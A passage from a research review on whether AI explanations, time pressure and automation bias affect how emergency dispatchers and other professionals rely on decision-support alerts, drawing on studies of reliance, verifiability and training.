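An explanation can correctly show why the classifier raised an alert without helping the dispatcher judge whether the alert is right. To be worth showing during a call, it has to help dispatchers follow more of the true alerts or reject more of the false ones, without an equal increase in the other kind of error. In dozens of experiments, mostly with text, images and tables of data, explanations have usually failed to do this. They have worked best when they let people check the answer themselves.

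### Why agreement is a poor measure

Many studies measure whether explanations make people trust predictions more or agree with them more often. Both can rise without decisions getting any better or worse. In an invented example, a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 70 of the right predictions and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 80 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 75 of the right predictions but rejects only 5 of the wrong ones. The operator now agrees with 90 predictions instead of 80, but still makes 80 correct decisions.

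| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed, out of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong predictions followed, out of 20 | 5 | 13 |
| Agreement with the model | 65% | 81% |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 75% |

The explanations make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People used to follow 75% of the right predictions and 25% of the wrong ones, and now they follow 85% and 65%. Their accuracy hasn't changed, because for every 100 predictions they follow eight more right ones and eight more wrong ones. The model is right four times out of five, so agreeing more often tends to raise accuracy, which offsets the decline in people's ability to tell the two apart.

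During the Copenhagen trial, 54 true alerts and 1,519 false ones contradicted dispatchers who had not sent a full response. If explanations persuaded dispatchers to act on an extra tenth of both, they would find about five more cardiac arrests and send about 150 needless responses. They could get the same result by acting on a random tenth of these alerts. An explanation helps only if it leads dispatchers to send fewer than about 28 needless responses for each additional arrest they find.

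Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people follow a model's right outputs and reject its wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that this standard depends on luck. If two loan applicants with identical details get the same prediction but only one repays, following the model counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow the model when they can expect it to do better than they would themselves. They call the first standard outcome-graded reliance and the second strategy-graded reliance.

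The second standard is fairer to a dispatcher, who can't know how a call will turn out. It still needs adjusting for emergency calls, because missing an arrest may be harmful enough to justify acting on an alert that is probably false. Over many calls, the best evidence is still separate counts of the true alerts dispatchers followed and the false alerts they rejected.

### Explained and unexplained predictions compared

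In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers chose material on which the model was about as accurate as the participants. In earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the model was far more accurate than the people, so people could improve just by agreeing with it.

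On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence scored 89%, and highlighting the words behind the prediction with LIME gave 88%. In the other two tasks, explanations also gave no significant gain over displaying confidence.

When the model was wrong, explaining its choice made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions. On book reviews, the explanations made them about 5 points more accurate, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there anyway. One of the researchers also picked out the most convincing phrases in the reviews by hand, but these did no better than the automatic highlights.

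Physicians have gained little from explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from another look at the scan, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

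Proponents of explanations hope they will expose a model that relies on the wrong things. In a 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them.

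University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians followed biased models even when the explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Explaining the biased predictions had an estimated benefit of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have undone more than half of the damage or slightly increased it.

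### Trust without influence

An experiment in Vienna comes closer to emergency work. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 anaesthetists and intensive care physicians to rate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts. The physicians then saw a computer's estimate, with or without an explanation, and gave a second rating. The researchers measured how far the advice moved them:

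weight on advice = (first rating − second rating) / (first rating − advice)

A physician who changes an estimate from 40% to 50% after receiving advice of 70% has given the advice a weight of one third. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, but the difference was not significant (P = .115). Physicians did not change their estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice.

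The physicians reported more trust in the system with explanations. When later asked to recall the two systems, they rated their trust in it at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the other. Both systems gave exactly the same advice, and the explanation was a chart of randomly generated values that contained no information about the patients.

One weakness of the trust ratings is that the researchers collected them at least seven months after the last session, when some physicians no longer remembered the systems. The experiment also measured how much the advice influenced physicians, not whether it made them more accurate. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose a display by asking dispatchers which one they trust most.

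### Deciding before seeing the advice

People may gain little from explanations because they don't think about them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prompt that thinking with cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated model identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

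Some participants saw the model's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click to see them, or had to wait 30 seconds for them. The results for finding the ingredient were as follows.

| | No model | Explained suggestion shown at once | Explained suggestion with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
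| Correct when the model was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The model was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so, judging from the figures, participants did about five points worse with forcing when the model was right. Even with forcing, they caught far fewer of the model's mistakes than people who had never seen its suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, and so no evidence that deciding first is better than the other two. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex.

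When an alert contradicts a dispatcher, the dispatcher has already reached a conclusion, as in a decide-first design. That should give some protection against over-reliance. It doesn't help with under-reliance, which was more visible in Copenhagen, and it might make that error worse if dispatchers defend their first answer.

### Explanations that people can verify

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people will often accept the prediction. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated model named an exit and was right 80% of the time.

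In the first study, some participants also saw the model's route drawn on the maze. When the model was wrong, its route passed through a wall. The drawn route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where tracing a route was far easier than finding one. It did not reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily on their own.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions ("left, up, right...") described the same route as the drawing but helped no more than the prediction alone. When the drawn route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong prediction, but only 15 people saw this version. In another study, participants relied less on wrong predictions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one.

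These explanations made errors easier to spot than real ones do, because the researchers paired every wrong prediction with a visibly impossible route. A real explanation for a wrong cardiac arrest alert may cite words that the caller did say and that do suggest an arrest.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that knowing how the model reached the answer is not enough. In one of their examples, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source says that Einstein was born in Ulm, which lets people verify his birthplace. In another, the highlighted text is praise from a film review. This doesn't let people verify that the review is favourable, because the next paragraph may call the film terrible.

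Fok and Weld support their thesis with 29 earlier results, checking whether a person and a model together did better than either alone. All five explanations that allowed verification passed this test. Of the 24 that did not allow verification, 21 failed the test, and in the other three cases, showing people the model's prediction and confidence without an explanation was enough to pass it. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Both also co-authored the study by Bansal and colleagues, so some of the evidence for the thesis comes from the people who proposed it.

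### What a dispatcher could verify

On an emergency call, the thesis favours explanations that name something the caller can observe.

| Shown on the screen | How the dispatcher could check it | What the check would settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Not breathing" | Have the caller watch the chest and say "now" at each breath | A great deal, since a patient who breathes normally is not in cardiac arrest |
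| "Eleven seconds between breaths" | Count the seconds with the caller | A great deal, if the caller can see the patient |
| "Blue lips" | Ask the caller to look | Whether the sign is present, though other emergencies can cause it |
| The caller's tone of voice | Listen | Little, since callers panic in many emergencies |
| A bright patch between 300 and 900 hertz | No practical check | Nothing |

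Often, checking an explanation can confirm a prediction but not refute it. If the model's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may still lead to the same exit. If the software highlights a phrase the caller never said, it misheard, but the patient could still be in cardiac arrest.

Highlighting "not breathing" may also help less than it seems to, because a dispatcher who asks about consciousness and breathing after every alert would do so without the highlight. Highlighting helps more when it prompts a check the dispatcher would have skipped, as "snoring" might in the call about the gasping man.

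Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person verify the answer. This is true when the dispatcher uses the highlight to choose a question, because "snoring" could lead to the right question even if the word had no effect on the software's estimate. But faithfulness matters at least as much when the dispatcher rejects the alert because the highlighted remark proves harmless, since something else may have caused the alert.

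### The combined evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with a model did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and models did together.

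Whether people or the model were better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the model 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the model 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the model.

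Sweden's MADLAD trial fits the second pattern. The model's advice seems to have improved dispatchers' choices, but they would probably have done better still by always following it. The Copenhagen result is harder to place because the software missed fewer cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did but raised more false alarms.

More recent evidence is more favorable to explanations. The same team's automated review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (P = .002). The comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. People can also improve on their own performance without telling right predictions from wrong ones, by agreeing more often with a model that is more accurate than they are. Across the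 171 results that included the model's own performance, people and models together still did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The review excludes simple classifiers, and its results may not apply to a detector that highlights words from a transcript. A language model can write an argument that a reader can follow, but the argument may mislead the reader if it isn't sound, even though a sound one may help.

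Individual studies also show that explanations can help people accept correct advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), people who had misunderstood a radiology report and then saw a correct prediction reached the right answer 88.9% of the time with an explanation and 76.4% without one. That kind of correction would be valuable for a dispatcher who is about to miss an arrest, but a service would also need to know how often the same explanations made dispatchers accept false alerts.

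*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), a study with 121 participants, can't show whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, because all the advice in its experiment was correct. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, makes the same criticism. When advice is always right, anything that makes people follow it more often will look like an improvement.

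A recent experiment in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* compared two ways of choosing similar past examples to show beside a prediction. With the new method, participants rated wrong predictions as less correct on average (2.49 rather than 2.83), while their ratings of right predictions barely changed (4.33 and 4.35). This suggests that the choice of past calls could matter if a dispatch service displayed them. However, the participants rated predictions without a caller waiting for instructions.

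### Speech and sound

Studies of audio explanations often measure how good people think the explanations are. In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), 20 people rated explanations of why a recording was fake. Giving a language model the output of attribution methods raised the rating for use of audible evidence from 1.75 to 3.75 out of 5. But every recording was fake, so the raters had no wrong detections to reject.

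*Beyond saliency* (2025) reports a pattern in models that recognise emotions in speech that could help people spot errors. The features behind correct predictions matched what experts expect, with fear much louder than sadness, but those behind wrong predictions often did not. For instance, loudness barely separated anger from sadness when the model was wrong. A program could use such mismatches to warn that a prediction is doubtful. However, these mismatches are averages over many recordings, and a listener judging a single recording might not notice anything odd.

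For cardiac arrest, the equivalent would be an alert that isn't based on the usual signs, such as one based only on a street name. Dispatchers might learn to dismiss such alerts, but they might then also dismiss true alerts based on phrases they didn't expect.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of explanations can fairly say that many of these experiments tested poor explanations on untrained people. A heat map over a brain scan, for example, does not give the surgeon a reason for the prediction. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, online workers spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews or 16 on the law questions, which is hardly enough time to learn how a model fails. *AutoAnalysis* finds that such workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

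The experiments with physicians weaken this reply, since the neurosurgeons and hospital clinicians knew their fields and still gained little or nothing from explanations. But physicians can know medicine without knowing how to read an attribution, and a service could train its dispatchers with examples of true and false alerts. It isn't known whether that would be enough.

The tasks were also artificial. A wrong answer about a beer review costs a participant a few cents, while dispatchers have a much stronger reason to take care, and the maze studies suggest that people check more carefully when more is at stake. Most of the experiments also used models that were right more often than not, whereas most of Copenhagen's alerts are false, so dispatchers there would start with a different attitude toward the alerts.

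Leaving out explanations also has drawbacks. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (2025), doctors received highly accurate advice without reasons and still misjudged 29% of cases. Their comments suggested that they wanted an explanation when the advice differed from their own estimate. A dispatcher who disagrees with an alert is in the same situation. But the physicians in Vienna showed that wanting an explanation is no evidence that it would help. Amann and colleagues favour explanations under certain conditions, but they also cite evidence that errors may be harder to notice in a model people can read, perhaps because users have too much information to process.

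### A fair test for dispatchers

A fair test would use trained dispatchers and callers who can answer their questions, because a highlight is most useful when it prompts the dispatcher to check something. Actors could play the callers, since recordings can't answer questions. A similar approach has worked in general practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) used 260 simulated consultations, in which physicians gave a correct diagnosis 65% of the time unaided and 75% with AI assistance.

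Each dispatcher would handle some calls with a bare alert and others with an explained one. In a third set of calls, the alert should appear with a few words highlighted at random. If dispatchers responded to random highlights as they did to real ones, the content of the explanation would make no difference. In a fourth set, dispatchers should see only an instruction to ask about breathing again, because an explanation that does no better than this simple prompt is not worth building.

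*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) compares no advice, plain advice and explained advice, but with only eight clinicians. A test with dispatchers would have to be much larger. Suppose dispatchers act on half of the correct alerts that contradict their own judgment, and explanations raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 390 such alerts with explanations and 390 without. Collecting these from live calls would take about nineteen years at the rate of the Copenhagen trial. In simulation, 65 dispatchers could supply them by handling twelve such calls each, though somewhat more calls would be needed if each dispatcher's decisions tend to be alike.

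The simulation would also need false alerts, ideally including some with convincing explanations. These could not be as frequent as in real use, because 390 true alerts would then require about 11,000 false ones. The researchers should therefore report separately what share of true alerts and what share of false alerts dispatchers followed, then apply these shares to the numbers of true and false alerts in real use. They would still have to allow for dispatchers trusting the software more than usual after a day with many true alerts.

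## What time pressure does to the use of advice and explanations

Most participants in tests of explanations could study them without a caller waiting. Time pressure can change how readily people follow advice and whether they look at the reasons for it. The direction of the change seems to depend partly on whether they have already decided when the advice arrives.

### Deadlines, rising costs and divided attention

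Under a hard deadline, a late answer is useless. An airport screener has a hard deadline if a new bag arrives every few seconds, whether or not they have decided about the last one. In other tasks, a late answer still helps, but less with each second of delay. Divided attention is a separate problem, because an operator may have minutes to decide but be unable to spend them on the screen while someone is talking.

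Dispatchers have no fixed deadline, but every minute of a cardiac arrest lowers the chance of survival. Their attention is also divided because they have to listen, speak and type, and it is hard to read text while following speech.

Experiments mostly use different kinds of pressure from those in dispatch. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes two usual methods in visual search studies: telling participants to be quick and setting an explicit time limit. Neither reproduces the pressure of a frightened caller, so the results below are only a rough guide to dispatch.

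### Two predictions about haste

People in a hurry might rely more on a machine's advice because accepting it takes less effort than working out an answer themselves. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they had less time.

Operators under time pressure might also fall back on their first impression. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied on their existing beliefs rather than on outside information. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave some participants only 4.5 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray, and later researchers cite the experiment as a case where time pressure reduced reliance on an automated aid.

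Anchoring could reconcile the two predictions. People often start from the first answer they have and adjust it until they run out of time or patience. Time pressure should therefore keep them close to whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own.

### When the advice comes first

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020), 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and a model's prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 67% of these false predictions when they had 25 seconds, but only 48% when they had 10. They rejected about one in ten of the other predictions at every time limit.

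The researchers had encouraged this trust by telling participants that the model was 85% accurate, when only 58% of its predictions in the test were right.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, also varied when the advice appeared. In their second experiment, 316 online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. A simulated model recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Each recommendation came with a short explanation. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien. They could overrun it, but would then treat fewer aliens in their 20 minutes, so the time pressure was closer to a growing penalty than to a deadline.

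| | Accuracy | Time per alien | Followed the model when its choice was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once, no timer | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| Advice at once, timer | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |
| No advice, no timer | 66% | 86 seconds | – |
| No advice, timer | 51% | 44 seconds | – |

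Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start followed poor recommendations much more often. Some of this was probably sensible, because half of those recommendations were for an acceptable medicine, and settling for one saved time. Having people answer before they saw the advice made this less common, but it took 14 seconds longer and accuracy was about the same.

The table also shows why relying on a model's advice under time pressure can help. The timer lowered accuracy by 15 points among people without advice, but by only 3 points among people with it. However, this model was right far more often than it was wrong. A dispatcher who relied on alerts in the same way would usually be wrong when an alert contradicted a well-founded judgement, because few such alerts are true.

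Time pressure affects experts similarly, though less strongly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts moved 48% of the way from their own estimates to the model's without the countdown, and 54% with it.

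Wrong estimates from the model turned experts' right answers into wrong ones equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but with so few cases that difference is only suggestive.

### When people have already decided

A dispatcher may already have a view before seeing an alert. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this sequence with puzzles about shapes and estimates of how many objects a picture contained. Participants answered alone, then saw the model's suggestion and gave a final answer. They generally stuck to their first answer, but were more likely to follow the model when they had longer to reconsider. Shortening the time for the first answer had no consistent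 effect.

This fits anchoring, and so do the results of the two dispatch trials. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared on average well over a minute into the call, when the dispatcher had probably formed an opinion, and it had little effect. In Sweden's MADLAD trial, dispatchers asked for advice before choosing a patient and usually followed it. But the trials differ in many other ways, so the timing of the advice may not explain the different results. Anchoring also doesn't explain why Swaroop's participants, when they answered before seeing the advice, followed poor advice slightly more often with the timer than without it.

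Extra time also has a drawback. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. They chose their own pace, so they may have spent longer on cases where they already doubted the model.

### Listening to a case while advice appears

The experiment closest to an emergency call used spoken reports, although participants only had to listen, while dispatchers also have to talk with callers. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians who treat severe injuries. Each listened to 12 simulated cases about injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports averaged 91 seconds, and participants had 30 more seconds to finish.

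In some cases, a screen summarised the findings as the speaker reported them. In others, it also showed a recommendation, correct three times out of four, after the report ended. Participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 134 of 408 decisions, about a third.

Participants who were still there when the recommendation appeared seldom changed their answers. They corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had already entered when the recommendation was correct, and abandoned 2 of 31 right answers when it was wrong. They seem to have distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, though the numbers are small.

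Participants decided correctly more often with the summary and recommendation than with no support (odds ratio 1.80). The recommendations can't explain all of this improvement. Final answers that participants chose before the report ended were 64% accurate with the summary and recommendation and 55% accurate with the summary alone, although the two screens were identical until then. Participants later corrected some early mistakes, which removed those answers from the count, but they corrected too few to explain the whole gap. The experiment had no untimed group, so it can't measure the effect of time pressure.

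In a dispatch service, an early alert can influence a dispatcher who is still undecided, but it will more often be false because it is based on fewer of the caller's words. A later alert is more reliable but easier to ignore.

### Whether anyone used the explanations

Swaroop and colleagues always paired their explanations with a recommendation. The pathologists likewise saw the model's estimate together with example images and marks on the cells it had detected. Neither experiment had a group that got advice without an explanation, so neither can show whether explanations still help people under time pressure.

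Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants took 41 seconds when they saw the advice immediately and 44 seconds when they had none. They were evidently doing more than copying the answer, but nobody knows how much of that time they spent on the explanation.

A simulation could measure how much dispatchers inspect before deciding. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants uncovered parts of an X-ray with a mouse, which let the researchers record how much they inspected. An eye tracker would suit dispatchers better, because uncovering words with a mouse would add work to the call.

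### A time budget for one alert

Nobody has measured how long a dispatcher needs to read an explanation during a call, so the budget below relies mostly on assumptions. But the 12 seconds for asking a question and hearing the answer come from the ambulance service's illustrative call about the gasping man.

| Step | Bare alert | Three highlighted words | One suggested question | Highlighted passage of 40 words | Basis |
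|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | Assumption |
| Reading the addition | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 10 s | Assumption of four words a second |
| Comparing with the call and choosing a question | 3 s | 3 s | 1 s | 6 s | Assumption |
| Asking and hearing the answer | 12 s | 12 s | 12 s | 12 s | One illustrative call |
| Starting to act | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s | Assumption |
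| Total | 20 s | 21 s | 20 s | 33 s | |

The differences between the columns matter more than the totals. Three words or a question take hardly longer than a bare alert, while the passage adds 13 seconds, which by the usual rule of thumb lowers the patient's chance of survival by about 2%. If listening to the caller halves the dispatcher's reading speed, the passage takes another 10 seconds and the three words take only one more second.

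In the Copenhagen trial, recognition came about 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. These intervals are the differences between the average alert and recognition times that Blomberg and colleagues report. Alert and recognition times each varied by more than a minute from call to call, so 20 seconds is not a limit for every call.

It also covers only arrests that the dispatcher recognised, because the others have no time of recognition, and this makes it unsuitable for some purposes. To speed up recognition of these arrests, an explanation would have to convince the dispatcher without another question. On the same assumptions, noticing the alert, reading three words, comparing them with the call and starting to act would take 9 seconds. This could save about 11 seconds, but the dispatcher would be acting on an alert that nobody had checked.

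Dispatchers never recognized 22 of the arrests despite a visible alert, so in those calls an explanation did not have to arrive before they reached their own judgment that it was an arrest. Alerts in that arm came 1.4 minutes into the call on average, and calls lasted 6.9 minutes. If the missed arrests were typical, the dispatcher had more than five minutes in which an explanation could still have helped. Attention was scarcer than time in those calls, although every minute of delay still harmed the patient.

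### What fits on the screen

The short time available favours showing two or three of the caller's own words, such as "gasping, snoring", rather than scores, charts or sentences. If there is room for one more, it could be the word that counted most against the alert, such as "breathing".

A suggested question may be better still, because the dispatcher can read it aloud. Chenais, Lagarde and Gil-Jardiné (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, describe Corti's system as advising dispatchers on what to ask next, so the format is plausible, although Copenhagen's dispatchers got only the alert. The best question will often be one the dispatcher has skipped. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that displays should point out missing information as well as summarise what is known. A short note such as "breathing not checked" would point out the gap. This is a prompt rather than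 an explanation, since it doesn't show why the model raised the alert.

A one-word confidence label can help people catch some of a model's errors. In a second experiment with 479 participants, Rastogi and colleagues gave some of them 25 seconds when the model was unsure and 10 when it was confident. These time limits made little difference unless the screen also labelled the model's confidence "low" or "high". When the model was unsure and wrong, participants who saw the label were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% of the time for those who had the same time limits but no label. People who never saw the model's prediction were right 61.8% of the time in such cases, so the label only partly offset the harm of showing a wrong prediction, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A word may be clearer than the colours that made little difference in the MADLAD trial, but a service would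 have to test that on its own staff.

The words should appear with the alert and stay on the screen. If they arrive several seconds later, they interrupt the dispatcher a second time, and holding the alert until they are ready would delay every true alert. If they stay on the screen, the dispatcher can read them during a pause, for instance while the caller goes to look at the patient. Cao's participants needed time to reconsider, and the pause may also give that time to a dispatcher who has dismissed the alert. Dispatchers probably won't read anything that requires a click.

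### What can wait until after the call

Some clinicians in Mastrianni's study ignored the system's recommendations because nobody had told them how it was trained. A briefing can give dispatchers this information before they see their first alert.

Dispatchers should also learn to read highlighted words in training, because alerts are too rare for them to learn this on the job. In an afternoon, an instructor can go through dozens of archived alerts, both true and false, with the full scores for every word. Keeping the first practice unhurried may matter. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off, and participants who had worked with the timer kept their hurried habits after it was removed. If dispatchers behave the same way, those who first see the explanations on live calls may learn to skip them. Later sessions should add a time limit and an actor playing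 the caller.

Slow explanation methods, and those that play back sound, should be used to review individual calls afterwards. Any highlighted word looks obvious to a reviewer who knows how the case ended, so the reviewer should first listen up to the alert and write down what they would have done, then see the explanation, and only then learn the outcome. Deciding first took Swaroop's participants 14 seconds longer under time pressure, a delay that matters during a cardiac arrest but not in a review the next morning.

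## Automation bias and the opposite error of ignoring alerts

People misuse a machine's advice even when they have plenty of time. Cockpit studies have mostly found that operators trust automation too much, while studies of hospital alarms have mostly found that staff stop responding. An ambulance service needs to know which error to expect, because a display that reduces one can increase the other.

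Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a dispatcher has a relative start chest compressions on a sleeping man because of an alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a dispatcher stops asking about a collapsed man's breathing because no alert has appeared. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat these as separate failures in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. In their account, wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency, the habit of no longer watching what the machine is supposed to watch.

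### Students and pilots in simulators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds.

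Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
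| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid still helped overall, because it led to about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. If the students had kept behaving the same way, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about one event in five.

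The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it can't explain these errors. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists the causes that Skitka and her co-authors proposed: people save effort where they can, work less hard when they share a task (even with a computer), and tend to obey anything that seems to have authority.

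Professional pilots made commission errors too. In a simulated flight described in Aviation Today, pilots received a false engine fire message. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not justify a shutdown.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A dispatcher who followed a false alert might likewise recall gasps that nobody described, so a review should rely on the recording of the call.

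Parasuraman and Manzey's review of such studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes both errors mainly to attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the automated task competes with the others for attention. The operator looks at the raw information less often, or looks at it without taking it in. The review finds that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it.

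### What training and reminders changed

Treating an alert as a prompt to check works only if dispatchers do check. In a second experiment, Skitka tried several ways of making people check, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Telling them they must verify every instruction had no significant effect. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message or giving them a partner who also had to watch the gauges.

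Only explaining automation bias to students reduced how often they followed wrong instructions. Those who had learned about the two errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as the other students.

This is a warning for services that add "please check" to their alerts. The experiment did not test the alternative of giving operators a specific question to read to the caller, but this may work better than the word "Verify", because operators would check the alert by asking the question.

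General training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians completed a 20-hour course on AI, then worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

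In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases. ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

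Dispatchers in Sweden's MADLAD trial hardly responded to a similar colour code. One difference is that the physicians' traffic light came from three other language models, so it could reveal an error that ChatGPT was confident about. In Copenhagen, the equivalent would be a second detector that used the sound of the call instead of the words. The physicians also had no caller on the line, and their trial can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the general accuracy figure.

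### Experience protects against some errors

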